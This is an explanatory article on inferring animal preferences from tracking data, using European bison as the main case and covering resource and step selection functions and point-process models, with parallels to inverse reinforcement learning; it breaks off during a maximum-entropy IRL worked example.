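# Inferring Preferences from Where Agents Spend Time: Lessons from Habitat Selection Ecology

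## What use, availability and preference mean

Habitat selection is the process by which animals come to use some kinds of place more than others. Ecologists study it by recording where animals go, now often with GPS collars, and comparing those places with the places where the animals could have gone. They usually hope to learn what the animals prefer. Machine learning researchers face a similar problem when they try to infer the goal of a person or program from where it goes and what it does. In both fields, the time an agent spends somewhere depends on what it wants, but also on what else is available and how hard the place is to reach.

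People mostly see European bison in forest. Kuemmerle, Levers and Bleyhl (2018), in *One size does not fit all*, gathered records from five free-ranging herds in Poland and found about 65% of them in forest. Klich, Stereńczak and colleagues (2023), in *An assessment of the habitat preferences of European bison*, cite an early survey that made about 75% of its observations in deciduous and mixed forest alone.

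Bison may use forest because they prefer it. They may also use it because there is little else where they live, in which case an animal wandering at random would be among trees just as often. Or they may prefer meadows but stay away because the meadows are far off or blocked by fences or people. The early survey cannot separate a preference for forest from a shortage of other habitat because, as Klich and colleagues note, it did not refer to the habitats available.

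Some evidence supports the third explanation. *Habitat preferences of European bison in contemporary European landscapes*, by Retez and colleagues, uses GPS tracks of 244 animals from 22 populations, virtually all the tracking data that exist for free-ranging bison. Where human influence was high, the bison used grassland less by day and more by night. The grass is the same at both times and no further away. Heat or light might also lead bison to graze at night, but neither would explain why the pattern is associated with human influence.

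### The terms

*Use*, or occupancy, is the share of an animal's time, or of its recorded locations, that falls in a kind of place. The 65% figure measures use. *Availability* is how much of each kind of place the animal could have used, as the analyst defines it. The simplest measure of selection is use divided by availability, and Couto, Bouchet and colleagues begin with it in their guide to the field, *Modelling habitat selection using tracking data from central place foraging species*.

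The same use can give very different ratios, depending on availability. Suppose an animal has 65% of its locations in forest. If forest covers 65% of the ground, the ratio is 1, which is what random wandering would give. If forest covers 40%, the ratio is about 1.6, and an ecologist would say the animal selects forest. If forest covers 90%, the ratio drops to about 0.7, while the ratio for open land rises to 3.5. The animal now seems to avoid forest, though it spends as much time there as before. A *selection estimate* is a number of this kind, whether a plain ratio or the output of a more elaborate model.

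Analysts have to decide what counts as available. Calenge (2011), in *Exploratory Analysis of the Habitat Selection by the Wildlife in R*, calls the definition of availability "necessarily subjective" and adds that availability is not a property of the system under study. An analyst may treat the whole study area as available to every animal, or may define a separate area for each one, for instance by drawing the smallest convex outline around all of its locations and counting everything inside as available. These areas can differ greatly in size. The Białowieża Forest covers about 600 square kilometres on the Polish side, and the six bison cows that Klich and colleagues tracked there used between 17 and 43 square kilometres each. An outline around one cow's locations can also include a fenced clearing that she could not enter and exclude a meadow that she could have reached but never did.

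*Accessibility* is how easily the agent could reach a place, given distance, barriers and the effort of moving. Couto and colleagues compare the animal to a diner choosing among restaurants that are open and within commuting distance. They focus mainly on animals that keep returning to a nest or den. Cape gannets, for example, kept returning to their nesting sites when their prey moved elsewhere, and their breeding success fell dramatically. Naively comparing use with availability would make it look as if the gannets avoided the distant fishing grounds, an error Couto and colleagues call "false avoidance". The reverse error, "false preference", occurs when ground close to the animal's path looks attractive because it makes up most of what the animal could reach at the time.

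*Preference* is what the agent would choose if the options were equally available and equally easy to reach. Many ecologists instead use the word for the selection estimate itself. Klich and colleagues placed as many random points in each bison cow's home range as there were recorded locations, so that under random use half of the points in each forest type would be recorded locations. They called a forest type preferred when the share of recorded locations was above half and avoided when it was below half. *Open habitats and species differences shape space use*, a study of 10 cattle and 17 horses at ten Danish rewilding sites, likewise treats use above availability as "illustrating a preference". Both calculations are valid, but neither shows that the animals would make the same choice elsewhere, as a reader might assume from the everyday meaning of "preference".

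Even the stricter definition is ambiguous, because fear of people can be treated as either an obstacle to reaching the meadow or a feature of the meadow itself. If it is an obstacle, the bison that waits for nightfall prefers grassland, and fear makes it harder to reach. If it is a feature, the bison prefers forest to a meadow with people in it, but prefers the same meadow to forest once they have left. An analyst has to choose one of these interpretations before "preference" has a definite meaning.

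### Johnson's four scales

In 1980 the ecologist Douglas Johnson divided selection into four orders, each nested inside the one before. First-order selection concerns the geographic range of a species. Second-order selection concerns where in that range an individual or group has its home range, the area it lives in. Third-order selection concerns how it uses different kinds of place within the home range, and fourth-order selection concerns what it takes there, such as particular food items. *Vertebrate Habitat Selections* (2022), a textbook chapter, illustrates the scheme with a picture showing the pileated woodpecker's geographic range, one home range, the resource patches inside it, and the carpenter ants the bird eats.

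The term "selection" applies only loosely at the top level of this hierarchy, where no individual woodpecker made a choice. The same chapter points out that climate and history have also influenced where species live.

Researchers have focused mostly on the two middle orders. *Same habitat types but different use*, a study of roe deer, describes the comparison made at each. At the second order, the analyst compares the mix of habitats in the home range with the mix in the surrounding landscape. This comparison is relevant to slow decisions such as dispersal and seasonal migration. At the third order, the analyst compares the time spent in each habitat with that habitat's share of the home range, which is relevant to daily feeding and resting.

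Comparing an animal's habitat use with the whole landscape can give a different answer from comparing it with the animal's home range. Suppose a landscape is 30% forest, and a bison whose home range is 90% forest spends 90% of its time there under trees. Its ratio for forest is 3 against the landscape, which indicates strong selection, but 1 against the home range, which appears to show no selection. The bison, its mother or whoever released it had already chosen a mostly forested area when the home range was established, and the second comparison leaves out that choice.

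*Every Bit Hurts*, a study of Blanding's turtles, a semi-aquatic North American species, reports this pattern at one site. Home ranges there had a larger share of forest, rock barren and alvar (flat limestone with very thin soil) than the wider landscape, but the turtles showed no significant selection within their home ranges. Turtles at two other sites showed no significant selection at either scale. Marsh came last in the landscape ranking, behind open water and even developed land. That is odd for a turtle that depends on wetlands, and it is a good reason not to read such a ranking as a list of needs.

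For bison, the answer also changes with the season. Retez and colleagues analysed bison tracks and found that the animals selected forest and avoided open land at the landscape scale. Within their home ranges, the bison selected forest during the growing season and cropland during the rest of the year, and did not strongly select grassland in any season. Scale does not always make such a difference. In the five Polish herds that Kuemmerle and colleagues studied, the association with forest barely changed between scales, although it varied a great deal between herds, some of which actively selected open areas. A claim that bison prefer forest therefore needs to specify the alternatives, which differ between Johnson's orders.

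### What disproportionate use is evidence of

Ecologists agree on how to compare use with availability but disagree about what can be inferred from the comparison. Many treat disproportionate use as a sign of what matters to the animal. This is reasonable up to a point. Time and energy are limited, and an animal that spends them in the wrong places eats less and raises fewer young, so heavy use of a scarce habitat suggests that the habitat supplies something important. A manager deciding where to release a herd may have no better evidence. Klich and colleagues take this view. They write that research on habitat preferences arises from the need to understand "the life demands of animals", and that recognising the best habitat helps reintroductions succeed. From more than 23,000 collar locations, they concluded that bison prefer forest with low canopy cover and few woody plants near the ground,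 and they hope that features like these will apply to bison everywhere.

Other researchers respond that a selection estimate describes what animals did under one set of conditions. Hawthorne Beyer and colleagues argued in 2010 that such an estimate does not reveal an animal's motivation. Beatrice Van Horne had warned in 1983 that a dense population can be a misleading sign of good habitat.

*Conservation implications of the refugee species concept and the European bison* (2012), by the ecologists Graham Kerley, Rafał Kowalczyk and others, defines a refugee species as one that can no longer reach its best habitat and survives in a worse one. Its observable habits then reflect the limits that others have forced on it. The hypothesis for the bison is that forest replaced open steppe after the last ice age, while growing human pressure drove the animals into the trees. Managers then saw bison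 in forests, concluded that they were forest animals, and kept them there, so later records reinforced that belief.

Several kinds of evidence support the idea without relying on where bison live now. The 2012 paper cites the animal's teeth, its diet and the behaviour of its newborn calves as typical of a grazer. *European Bison as a Refugee Species*, a study of chemical traces in old bones, places the bison of the early Holocene, just after the last ice age, in fairly open, tundra-like country. Bison have also taken to open ground when they had the chance. Undark's *In a Forest in Poland, a Battle Over Beetles, Bark, and Bison* (2016) describes a herd on grassy dunes in the Netherlands, and another that was released into dense woodland in western Poland and moved to the grasslands of an active military training area.

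This evidence is persuasive against the claim that bison are forest specialists, but it is weaker support for the claim that they are grassland animals in the wrong place. The bone study describes them as mixed feeders that also ate shoots and leaves, so they could already survive when the forest spread. Małgorzata Krasińska, who studied bison for more than fifty years, accepted that they came from the steppe but told Undark that they had adapted to forest and that she saw no reason to change their management. Retez and colleagues, who had far more tracking data than earlier researchers, concluded that bison are neither forest specialists nor confined to forest today.

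A defender of the refugee hypothesis could reply that those tracks, too, come from landscapes full of people, where the best grassland may be farmed or unsafe. More tracks from such landscapes will not answer that objection. The Białowieża collar data will not answer it either, because Klich and colleagues deliberately left open land out of their analysis, so their results can rank kinds of forest against each other but cannot compare forest with meadow. The 2012 paper proposed an experiment that would change what is available to the animals by releasing herds into very different habitats and seeing how they fare.

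### The same problem in machine learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error to collect as much *reward* as possible. Its terms also describe a bison fairly well. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as the animal's position and the time of day. An *action* is something the agent can do there, such as walking north. *Transitions* are the probabilities of reaching each possible next state after a given action. A *policy* sets how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. The *visitation frequency*, which some researchers call the occupancy measure, is how often the agent is in each state when it follows a policy for a long time.

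Reward is what a state or an action gives at once. In chess it might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *Value* also includes the rewards the agent can collect later, usually discounted for delay. The distinction matters to anyone who counts visits. A bare strip of plantation between two meadows has low reward because it offers no food, but its value is high because it leads to the meadows, and a bison that uses both crosses it every day.

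A programmer can write down the reward for chess, but for many tasks nobody knows how. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats an earlier example of training a robot to "clean a table or scramble an egg". *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers from observed behaviour the reward that would explain it. The behaviour may come from *demonstrations*, in which someone performs the task for the learner's benefit, or from *logs*, the records that people and AI agents leave in their ordinary activity.

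A simpler approach, imitation learning, copies the policy without inferring the goal behind it. Researchers go further for much the same reason that ecologists want to know preferences and not only map use. Rawat and Rust give an economic example. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour could not show what a lower one would do. Economists therefore estimated what drivers wanted from the choices they made under the high tax, and used that to predict their choices under other tax rates. A copy of the drivers' existing habits could not have made those predictions.

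Inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour requires an assumption about the agent, normally that it acts to maximise its expected reward given its beliefs. The inference must also allow for behaviour that looks partly random. Economists usually explain this randomness by supposing that the agent sees things the observer does not, just as an animal may know about a wolf den that is missing from an ecologist's map. Even with these assumptions, several different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

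| Machine learning | Nearest counterpart in ecology |
|---|---|
| State | A place, often with the season or time of day |
| Action | A move, or a decision to stay |
| Transitions | Much of accessibility: distance, barriers, how far an animal can get in an hour |
| States the agent could reach | Availability |
| Policy | The animal's habits of movement and choice |
| Visitation frequency | Use, or occupancy |
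| Reward | What a place offers in itself; the closest match to preference |
| Value | What a place offers together with the places it leads to |
| Demonstrations | No exact match; a track, if the analyst assumes that every move served the animal's ends |
| Logs | Collar records, sightings, droppings |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Inferring preference from use and availability |

The difficulty of movement has no fixed row in this table. A steep slope slows a bison, which is part of the transitions, and tires it, which a programmer would normally represent as a negative reward. Someone who infers a reward from the bison's track without accounting for this tiredness will wrongly conclude that bison dislike the plants at the top of the hill.

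## Comparing use with availability

A ratio of use to availability is enough for comparing two or three kinds of place. But ecologists usually want to consider several features at once, such as canopy cover, slope and distance to the nearest road, which vary continuously and are often correlated. They therefore fit a *resource selection function*, a model that gives the relative likelihood that an animal uses a place, given the place's features and a fixed sample of available places.

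### The basic model

Let x stand for the features of a place, such as its canopy cover and slope. Let a(x) be the density of available places with those features, which is a measure of how common they are in the area the analyst has marked out. Let u(x) be the density of the same features among the places the animal used. The model is

u(x) = w(x) a(x) / W, where W = ∫ w(z) a(z) dz.

The function w is the selection weight. If it is the same everywhere, u equals a, and the animal uses each kind of place in proportion to how common it is. If one kind of place has twice the weight of another, the animal uses it twice as much per hectare available. W is the average weight over all the available ground, and dividing by it makes the densities of use add up to one. Multiplying every weight by ten would also multiply W by ten and leave u unchanged, so only the relative weights can be estimated from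 the data. Statisticians call u a weighted distribution.

Ecologists nearly always choose w(x) = exp(b·x), or exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …), with one coefficient for each feature. The exponential keeps the weights positive and makes the effects of the features multiply. If the coefficient for canopy cover is 0.2 per ten percentage points, each extra ten points multiplies the weight by about 1.22, however steep the ground is. Ecologists read a positive coefficient as selection and a negative one as avoidance.

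To estimate b, the analyst takes the n₁ recorded locations, scatters n₀ random points over the available area, labels the first group 1 and the second 0, and fits a logistic regression. This standard method models the logarithm of the odds of a label as a sum of effects. It works here because, among the pooled points with features x, the expected ratio of used to available points is n₁u(x) to n₀a(x). Substituting the model for u(x) cancels a(x) and leaves

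log odds = log(n₁/n₀) − log W + b·x.

The slopes of the regression are therefore the coefficients b. The intercept is log(n₁/n₀) − log W, and it has no biological meaning because the analyst chose n₀. Suppose an animal has 14 of its 50 locations in forest, and forest is half of the available ground. With 50 random points, about 25 fall in forest, and the regression gives a forest point a 36% chance of being "used" (14 out of 39). With 5,000 random points, that chance falls to 0.6%, even though the animal's locations are the same. The slopes also stay the same, apart from sampling error.

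### Fifty locations in meadow and forest

In their 2010 paper, Beyer and colleagues used a small example to show how much the slopes depend on availability. An animal has 36 locations in meadow and 14 in forest. Let r be meadow's share of the available ground, and give forest a weight of 1, so that meadow's weight is exp(b). The model then makes the odds of finding the animal in meadow r·exp(b)/(1 − r). Setting this equal to 36/14 gives

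b = log[((1 − r)/r)(36/14)].

If meadow is half of the available ground (r = 0.5), b is about 0.94, and the animal seems to select meadow quite strongly. At r = 0.72, b is 0. At r = 0.9, b is −1.25, and the animal seems to avoid meadow. A larger sample would not resolve this disagreement. With 50 independent locations and a known r, the standard error is about 0.32, so the estimates at r = 0.5 and r = 0.9 are both statistically significant, with opposite signs.

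This variation in r could arise because only the analyst's boundary changes, or because the animals live in different landscapes but keep to a similar routine, perhaps grazing for 72% of the day and resting under trees for the rest. With a constant weight (b fixed at 0.94), meadow use should rise from 72% to 96% as meadow increases from half of the ground to nine tenths. If use stays at 72%, b has to fall. Ecologists call such a change in b a functional response, and field studies have found many.

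This is why Beyer and colleagues denied that a selection estimate reveals motivation. The same motivation can produce a positive coefficient in one landscape and a negative one in another. They also argued that estimates based on different samples of availability are not directly comparable, which is a problem for ranking populations by how much they "prefer" forest, and that a high estimate does not necessarily mean the habitat helps the animal survive and breed. Nor does an important habitat always produce a high estimate. An animal might need a salt lick for ten minutes a week and use it no more than its area would predict.

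For a fixed map and definition of availability, the coefficient still correctly describes how use was distributed, and it may predict where the same animals will be next month. But it is a poor guide to what they would do if someone cleared half the forest.

### Shares that must sum to one

Analysts also go wrong when they test each habitat separately. Suppose a landscape is 40% forest, 40% meadow and 20% marsh, and a bison avoids the marsh but otherwise wanders at random. It spends half its time in forest and half in meadow. The ratio of use to availability is then 1.25 for each, so the bison appears to prefer both forest and meadow, although it only avoided marsh. Because shares of time must add up to one, less time in one habitat always means more in another.

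Aebischer, Robertson and Kenward (1993), in *Compositional Analysis of Habitat Use From Animal Radio-Tracking Data*, dealt with this by comparing habitats in pairs. For habitats i and j, they calculate

log(use of i / use of j) − log(availability of i / availability of j).

For the bison above, the figure for forest against meadow is zero, as it should be. The starting point is the same weighted distribution, written for a list of habitat types instead of continuous features. The meadow coefficient in the example of the 50 locations is exactly this difference of logarithms.

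The pairwise figures can be used to rank the habitats. Suppose an animal spends 60% of its time in forest, 30% in meadow and 10% in marsh, where the available shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. The figures put meadow 0.22 above forest and 1.50 above marsh, and forest 1.28 above marsh, so meadow ranks first even though the animal spends twice as long in forest. Aebischer and colleagues average each pairwise figure over all the tracked animals, then test whether use as a whole departs from random before they rank the habitats and check which differences in rank are reliable. They recommend doing this at both Johnson's second and third orders.

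The method needs an adjustment when an animal never entered a habitat that was available to it, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The paper replaces the zero with a share smaller than any recorded, on the grounds that use was too low to detect. But using 0.0001 instead of 0.001 shifts that animal's figure by 2.3, more than any of the differences in the example above, and in a study of eight or ten animals this could change the ranking.

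### Used places in the available sample

Random points scattered over a study area sometimes land on places the animal has used. *Use and Interpretation of Logistic Regression in Habitat-Selection Studies* (Keating and Cherry, 2004) started a dispute over whether this matters. It illustrates the issue with the nests of the Hungarian horntail, a dragon from the Harry Potter books. If nests are easy to see, a researcher can sample trees at random and note which ones have nests, or can sample nest trees and empty trees separately. If nests are hard to see, the researcher can only follow tagged females to their nests and compare those trees with a random sample of all trees, some of which may contain unnoticed nests. Habitat studies usually use this last design, and economists call its comparison group "contaminated controls".

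Suppose an animal visits 60 of 100 meadow patches and 30 of 100 forest patches, so a meadow patch is twice as likely to be visited. Comparing visited patches (60 to 30) with all patches (100 to 100) gives the correct ratio, 2. Comparing visited patches with unvisited ones (40 to 70) gives 3.5, which is a ratio of odds and overstates the difference in probability. The random sample should therefore include used places in their natural proportion. It is a mistake to treat that sample as a set of places the animal never used, and Keating and Cherry list several published studies that did so.

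Keating and Cherry's other objections concern probabilities. If exp(b·x), with a suitable constant, is the probability that the animal uses a place, it must never exceed 1, but ordinary logistic regression does not enforce this. In one simulation the fitted maximum exceeded 1 in 505 of 1,000 runs. The true maximum in that simulation was exactly 1, so ordinary sampling error would put about half of the estimates above 1. In a more troubling simulation, the true relationship between elevation and use was an S-shaped curve, which an exponential can only imitate with extra polynomial terms. Three quarters of the fitted models produced probabilities above 1, one of them as high as 5.71, and some gave nearly the same score to places with very different true probabilities of use. For a published model of fernbirds, Keating and Cherry calculated that the fitted probabilities could be valid only if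 the birds used no more than about one site in 12,500.

Chris Johnson and colleagues replied in 2006 by rederiving the likelihood for separate random samples of used and available places. They showed that logistic regression software maximises this likelihood whether or not the two samples overlap. They also added known caribou locations to the available sample in a woodland caribou dataset. One coefficient shrank, but the change exceeded sampling error only when more than a fifth of the "available" points were places that caribou had used.

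The reply is right about the relative weights, which are all most ecologists want. Keating and Cherry are right that the method cannot estimate the absolute probability that an animal uses a place, and that a model with the wrong shape can mislead even about relative use. The alternative they examined, which economists had developed, estimates absolute probabilities from the same kind of data, but less precisely than when both use and non-use can be observed. In their simulation, the standard error for elevation was 0.44, compared with 0.18 when they could observe both. The fitting procedure also often failed unless it started close to the right answer.

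### Locations that are not independent

The standard error of 0.32 for the meadow coefficient assumed 50 independent locations. But they might have come from only ten visits, with five consecutive fixes on each. An animal that is in a meadow at noon is very likely to still be there ten minutes later, so the extra fixes add little information. If they add none, the true standard error is about 0.70, and the estimate of 0.94 is no longer distinguishable from zero. Modern collars record more often, which makes this problem worse.

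Aebischer and colleagues pointed out a second form of the problem. Animals differ from each other, so we can learn almost nothing about squirrels in general from a thousand locations of one squirrel. They therefore use the number of animals as the sample size. Recording locations more often then does no harm, because it only describes each animal's path more precisely. The collar study of bison in the Białowieża Forest recorded thousands of locations, but by this standard its sample size was six.

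Ecologists have since found ways to keep the individual locations in the model. In *Inferring resource selection and utilization distributions from irregular and error-prone animal tracking data* (2026), Dupont, McClintock and colleagues list three: thinning the data until the remaining locations are roughly independent, giving less weight to locations recorded close together in time, or keeping the estimates and widening their error margins. A fourth approach handles differences between animals. In *Hierarchical animal movement models for population-level inference* (2016), Mevin Hooten and colleagues give each animal its own coefficients and treat these as draws from a population, whose average is the quantity of interest.

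An animal's position at noon determines where it could be at 12:10, so the dependence between locations contains information about availability. The approaches above all treat this dependence as a nuisance.

### Step selection

A resource selection function assumes that the whole study area is available to the animal at every moment. But a bison whose collar reports its position every hour cannot reach most of a 600-square-kilometre forest between reports. A *step selection function* compares each move with other moves the animal could have made from the same point. *Analyzing animal movement using deep learning* (2026) describes step selection functions as the most common framework for analysing animal movement.

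Suppose the animal is at A. The probability density of finding it at B one time step later is

p(B | A) = φ(B | A) w(B) / K(A), where K(A) = ∫ φ(z | A) w(z) dz.

Here φ is the *movement kernel*, the distribution of next positions if habitat made no difference, and w(B) is the selection weight of the features at B. The formula is the same weighted distribution as before, except that a kernel that moves with the animal replaces the fixed availability a(x). K(A) is the average selection weight of the places within reach of A.

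In the version that Daniel Fortin and colleagues introduced in 2005, the analyst collects the lengths and turning angles of all the observed steps. For each observed step, the analyst draws a set of random steps from those distributions, starting at the same point. Conditional logistic regression then estimates b by comparing each observed step only with its own random alternatives. If a bison's step ended in meadow, and two of its ten random alternatives ended in meadow and eight in forest, that step contributes a factor of exp(b)/(3exp(b) + 8) to the likelihood, which is 1/11 if b is zero and about 0.16 if b is 0.94. The estimate is the value of b that maximizes the product of these factors over all the steps. The model has no intercept because it would cancel from the numerator and denominator.

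The approach makes availability much less arbitrary, but the weights still describe one step at a time. A bison that crosses a bare plantation to reach a meadow two hours away will seem to select plantation during the first hour.

Estimating the kernel before the selection weights also biases the results, because the observed steps already reflect the animal's habitat preferences. If a bison likes small meadows and stays inside them, its steps will be short, and the analyst will conclude that bison naturally take short steps. The random alternatives will then mostly fall inside the same meadow, leaving little forest to compare with the meadow.

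### Estimating movement and selection together

Avgar, Potts and colleagues (2015), in *Integrated step selection analysis*, solved this by estimating both parts at once. The analyst starts with a provisional distribution of step lengths, then includes step length and its logarithm in the regression alongside the habitat features. The coefficients on these two variables correct the provisional distribution.

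The correction is simple when step lengths follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. The logarithm of its density is (shape − 1)·log(length) − length/scale, plus a constant, so adding terms in length and log(length) to it gives another gamma distribution with different parameters. Suppose the provisional shape is 2 and the scale is 200 metres, so that the average step is 400 metres. If the regression gives a coefficient of 0.5 for log(length) and 0.001 per metre for length, the corrected shape is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the corrected scale is 1/(1/200 − 0.001) = 250 metres. If habitat had no effect on movement, the average step would be 625 metres. Including the cosine of the turning angle in the regression similarly corrects the estimate of the animal's tendency to keep going in one direction.

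The analyst can also let the movement terms vary with habitat or time of day, for example to test whether an animal travels faster by day. The same feature can appear in both parts of the model. Deep snow may slow an animal wherever it is, which affects φ, and the animal may also choose to end its steps where the snow is thin, which affects w. This partly separates the effects of a steep slope that both slows and tires a bison. The slowing goes into the movement kernel, but if the bison avoids the slope because climbing tires it, that avoidance still counts as habitat selection. Avgar and colleagues make this division by assuming that terrain affects the kernel only through the mechanics of moving.

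Joint estimation also changes the meaning of the random points. They become a way of approximating the integral K(A), which has no exact solution on a real map. Michelot, Klappstein and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding step selection analysis through numerical integration*, argue that it is misleading to regard them as a sample of what was available once the kernel is itself being estimated, though that reading is natural in the 2005 version, where the points come from the movement kernel. The points can come from the provisional kernel, a uniform scatter or a regular grid, as long as the calculation corrects for how they were chosen. Using too few biases the estimate, and adding more improves it. Adding points does not change what was available to the animal, which is part of the model, in φ.

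The exponential form of w can also be too simple. *Analyzing animal movement using deep learning* gives the example of an animal that prefers moderate vegetation because open ground exposes it to predators and dense growth is hard to walk through. A single coefficient for vegetation cannot represent a preference that rises and then falls. Analysts can add a squared term, and the paper offers neural networks as a more flexible alternative.

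### From single steps to long-run use

One might expect the two kinds of model to give the same coefficients for the same animal, since both use the letter w for a selection weight. They generally do not, and Michelot, Blackwell and Matthiopoulos (2017), in *Linking resource selection and step selection models for habitat preferences in animals*, explain why. Their starting point is a result by Barnett and Moorcroft from 2008. If an animal follows a step selection rule for a long time, the density of its locations at A settles down to

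π(A) ∝ w(A) K(A).

Long-run use of a place depends on its own weight and on the average weight of the places around it. The formula is easy to check if the kernel φ is symmetric, so that without habitat effects a move from A to B is as likely as a move from B to A. The flow of moves from A to B is then π(A) p(B | A), which is proportional to w(A) K(A) × φ(B | A) w(B) / K(A). K(A) cancels, leaving w(A) φ(B | A) w(B). The flow from B to A is the same, so the distribution does not change.

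At one extreme, the animal can reach anywhere in the study area in one step, so K is the same everywhere, long-run use is proportional to w, and the two kinds of model agree. At the other, the animal's steps are very short compared with the habitat patches. Nearly everything within reach of a meadow location is then also meadow, so K is close to w and long-run use is roughly proportional to w squared.

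Suppose half the landscape is meadow, and meadow has a weight of 2.57 against 1 for forest, which corresponds to the coefficient of 0.94. An animal that can go anywhere in one step spends 72% of its time in meadow. With the same weights, an animal that takes short steps among large patches spends about 87% of its time there. Preference affects the second animal twice, because it makes a step from meadow into forest less likely by a factor of 2.57 and a step from forest into meadow more likely by the same factor. The first animal chooses afresh at each step, regardless of where it is, so its preference counts once.

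Fitting both models to the second animal's track would give a step selection coefficient of 0.94 and a resource selection coefficient of about 1.89. Both are correct, because the first describes choices over a single step and the second describes where the animal ends up. The step coefficient also depends on how often the collar reports, because an animal can reach more places in a day than in an hour. Dupont and colleagues therefore warn that step selection results from collars with different schedules are not comparable.

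Ecologists can get from one to the other by fitting a step selection function and then simulating a long track from it. Michelot and colleagues wanted a model in which the coefficients would agree without simulation, and they borrowed it from statistics. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of algorithms that explore a complicated distribution in small random steps. Their rules guarantee that the share of time spent at each point eventually matches a chosen target. If the target is the resource selection function, scaled to add up to one, then the algorithm's rules for moving can serve as a model of how an animal moves. The version they propose, the local Gibbs sampler, works like this:

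1. From the current location, pick a random point c within a distance r.
2. Consider all the places within a distance r of c.
3. Move to one of them, with probability proportional to its selection weight.

The new model works because it chooses the next location by way of c. An older model drew the next location from a circle around the animal itself, so the chance of moving from A to B depended on the total weight around A, and the chance of returning depended on the total weight around B. These totals differ, which is why K affects long-run use. In the new model, the relevant total is that of the circle around c, and the same circle could be used for a move in either direction. The flows between A and B then balance exactly when long-run use is proportional to w. On a simulated track of 3,000 locations with true coefficients of −1 and 4, the method estimated −0.86 and 4.15.

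Michelot, Blackwell and colleagues (2018), in *Inference in MCMC step selection models*, allow other distributions of step length and fit the model to the track of a plains zebra. They acknowledge that c, the random point chosen before each step, has no biological interpretation. The model also needs locations at regular intervals. Its main limitation for inferring preferences is that the coefficients agree by construction. The model assumes that how an animal moves affects only how quickly it covers its range, not how it eventually divides its time. If a road or a steep valley keeps a zebra away from good grass for years, the model will give that grass a low weight.

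A continuous-time version doesn't need locations at regular intervals. In the Langevin model that Dupont and colleagues use, an animal's velocity depends on friction, which gradually reduces the influence of its earlier direction, on random disturbance, and on a pull towards nearby ground with a higher selection weight. Use over time is again proportional to the resource selection function, assuming the whole study area is equally accessible in the long run. Dupont and colleagues extended the model to allow for errors in the recorded locations, which can be large for marine animals. The usual practice is to smooth the track first and then analyse it as if it were exact. When they did this for a narwhal, the estimated selection coefficient was much closer to zero than in the extended model.

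### One family of models

All of these methods turn out to be versions of a single kind of statistical model, the point process, which describes how points are scattered over a map. The simplest useful case is the inhomogeneous Poisson process. It has an intensity λ(s), the expected number of points per unit area near location s, and points fall independently of each other. For observed points s₁ to sₙ, the log-likelihood is

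log λ(s₁) + … + log λ(sₙ) − ∫ λ(s) ds.

The first terms favour a high intensity where the animal was, while the integral penalises a high intensity everywhere else. Let the intensity be a constant times a(s)w(s), the availability of the location times its selection weight. Given that there are n points, each is an independent draw from a(s)w(s)/∫a(z)w(z)dz, the weighted distribution with which the section began. Hooten and colleagues describe the resource selection function as a point process conditional on the number of locations.

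Logistic regression is then a way to compute the integral. David Warton and Leah Shepherd showed in *Poisson point process models solve the "pseudo-absence problem"* (2010) that, as the analyst adds random points, the slopes of the regression approach those of the Poisson process, but the intercept does not. In practice, the analyst has enough random points when adding more no longer changes the slopes. William Fithian and Trevor Hastie showed in *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data* (2012) that, even with a limited number of random points, the slopes converge to those of the Poisson process as the weight on those points increases.

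Counting locations in grid cells and fitting a Poisson regression also leads to the same model as the cells shrink. *Comparative interpretation of count, presence-absence and point methods for species distribution models*, by Aarts, Fieberg and Matthiopoulos, compares this approach with the other common ways of arranging the data. Their textbook chapter, *Observation models for different types of usage data*, uses weighted distributions and the Poisson process as the common framework for most of the field.

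A step selection function fits the same description if the intensity changes after every fix. When the animal is at A, the intensity at B is φ(B | A)w(B), and the process places exactly one point, the animal's next location. Avgar and colleagues cite work from 2013 that treats a whole track as a point process in space and time. *Animal Movement Models with Mechanistic Selection Functions* (2019) replaces the usual exponential form with one derived from an equation for how animals spread through a landscape, and applies it to a mountain lion in Colorado.

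| Method | What the analyst compares use with | What a coefficient describes |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional analysis | Shares of each habitat in an area | Use of one habitat relative to another |
| Resource selection function | A fixed sample of available places | Long-run use per unit of available ground |
| Step selection function | Steps like those the animal took | Choice of where to end the next step |
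| Integrated step selection | Steps it would take without habitat effects, estimated from the same data | The same choice, with less bias from movement |
| Local Gibbs and Langevin models | The whole study area, reached gradually | Both the next move and long-run use |

The point process view also makes the dispute over contamination much less important. Keating and Cherry objected to fitted probabilities greater than 1. The probability that an animal uses a patch depends on the size of the patch and the length of observation, and over a long enough period it may approach 1 everywhere. A point process model instead estimates an intensity, which is a number of locations per square kilometre, so a value of 5.71 is valid.

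## Recovering a reward from visits

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. Unlike a point process model, it is meant to separate a place's reward from its value. The analyst supplies the transitions and looks for the reward that best explains the recorded behaviour.

### A hub and two rooms

Suppose a hub H joins two rooms, A and B. At every step, the agent must move from H to one of the rooms, or from a room back to H. In its log, 50% of the steps are in H, 40% in A and 10% in B. Although H has the most visits, an agent that moved at random would also spend 50% of its time there, with 25% in each room. The agent has a choice only at H, where it goes to A four times out of five.

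### From a reward to predicted visits

The method starts with a formula for the reward, usually a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a) = θ·x(s, a).

Here x(s, a) lists the features of taking action a in state s, and θ is a list of weights, much like the coefficients b in a resource selection function. For the hub, we use one feature per place, equal to 1 when the agent arrives there. The weights are then the rewards for arriving, r(H), r(A) and r(B).

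Next, the analyst works out how an agent with those rewards would behave, using the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions a

p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Q is the value of taking action a and then carrying on, s′ is the next state, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning sets V to the largest Q, and the agent always takes the best action. The logarithm of the sum is slightly larger than that maximum, and the resulting policy takes better actions more often without ruling out worse ones. Because V and Q depend on each other, the analyst starts with a guess and applies the equations repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

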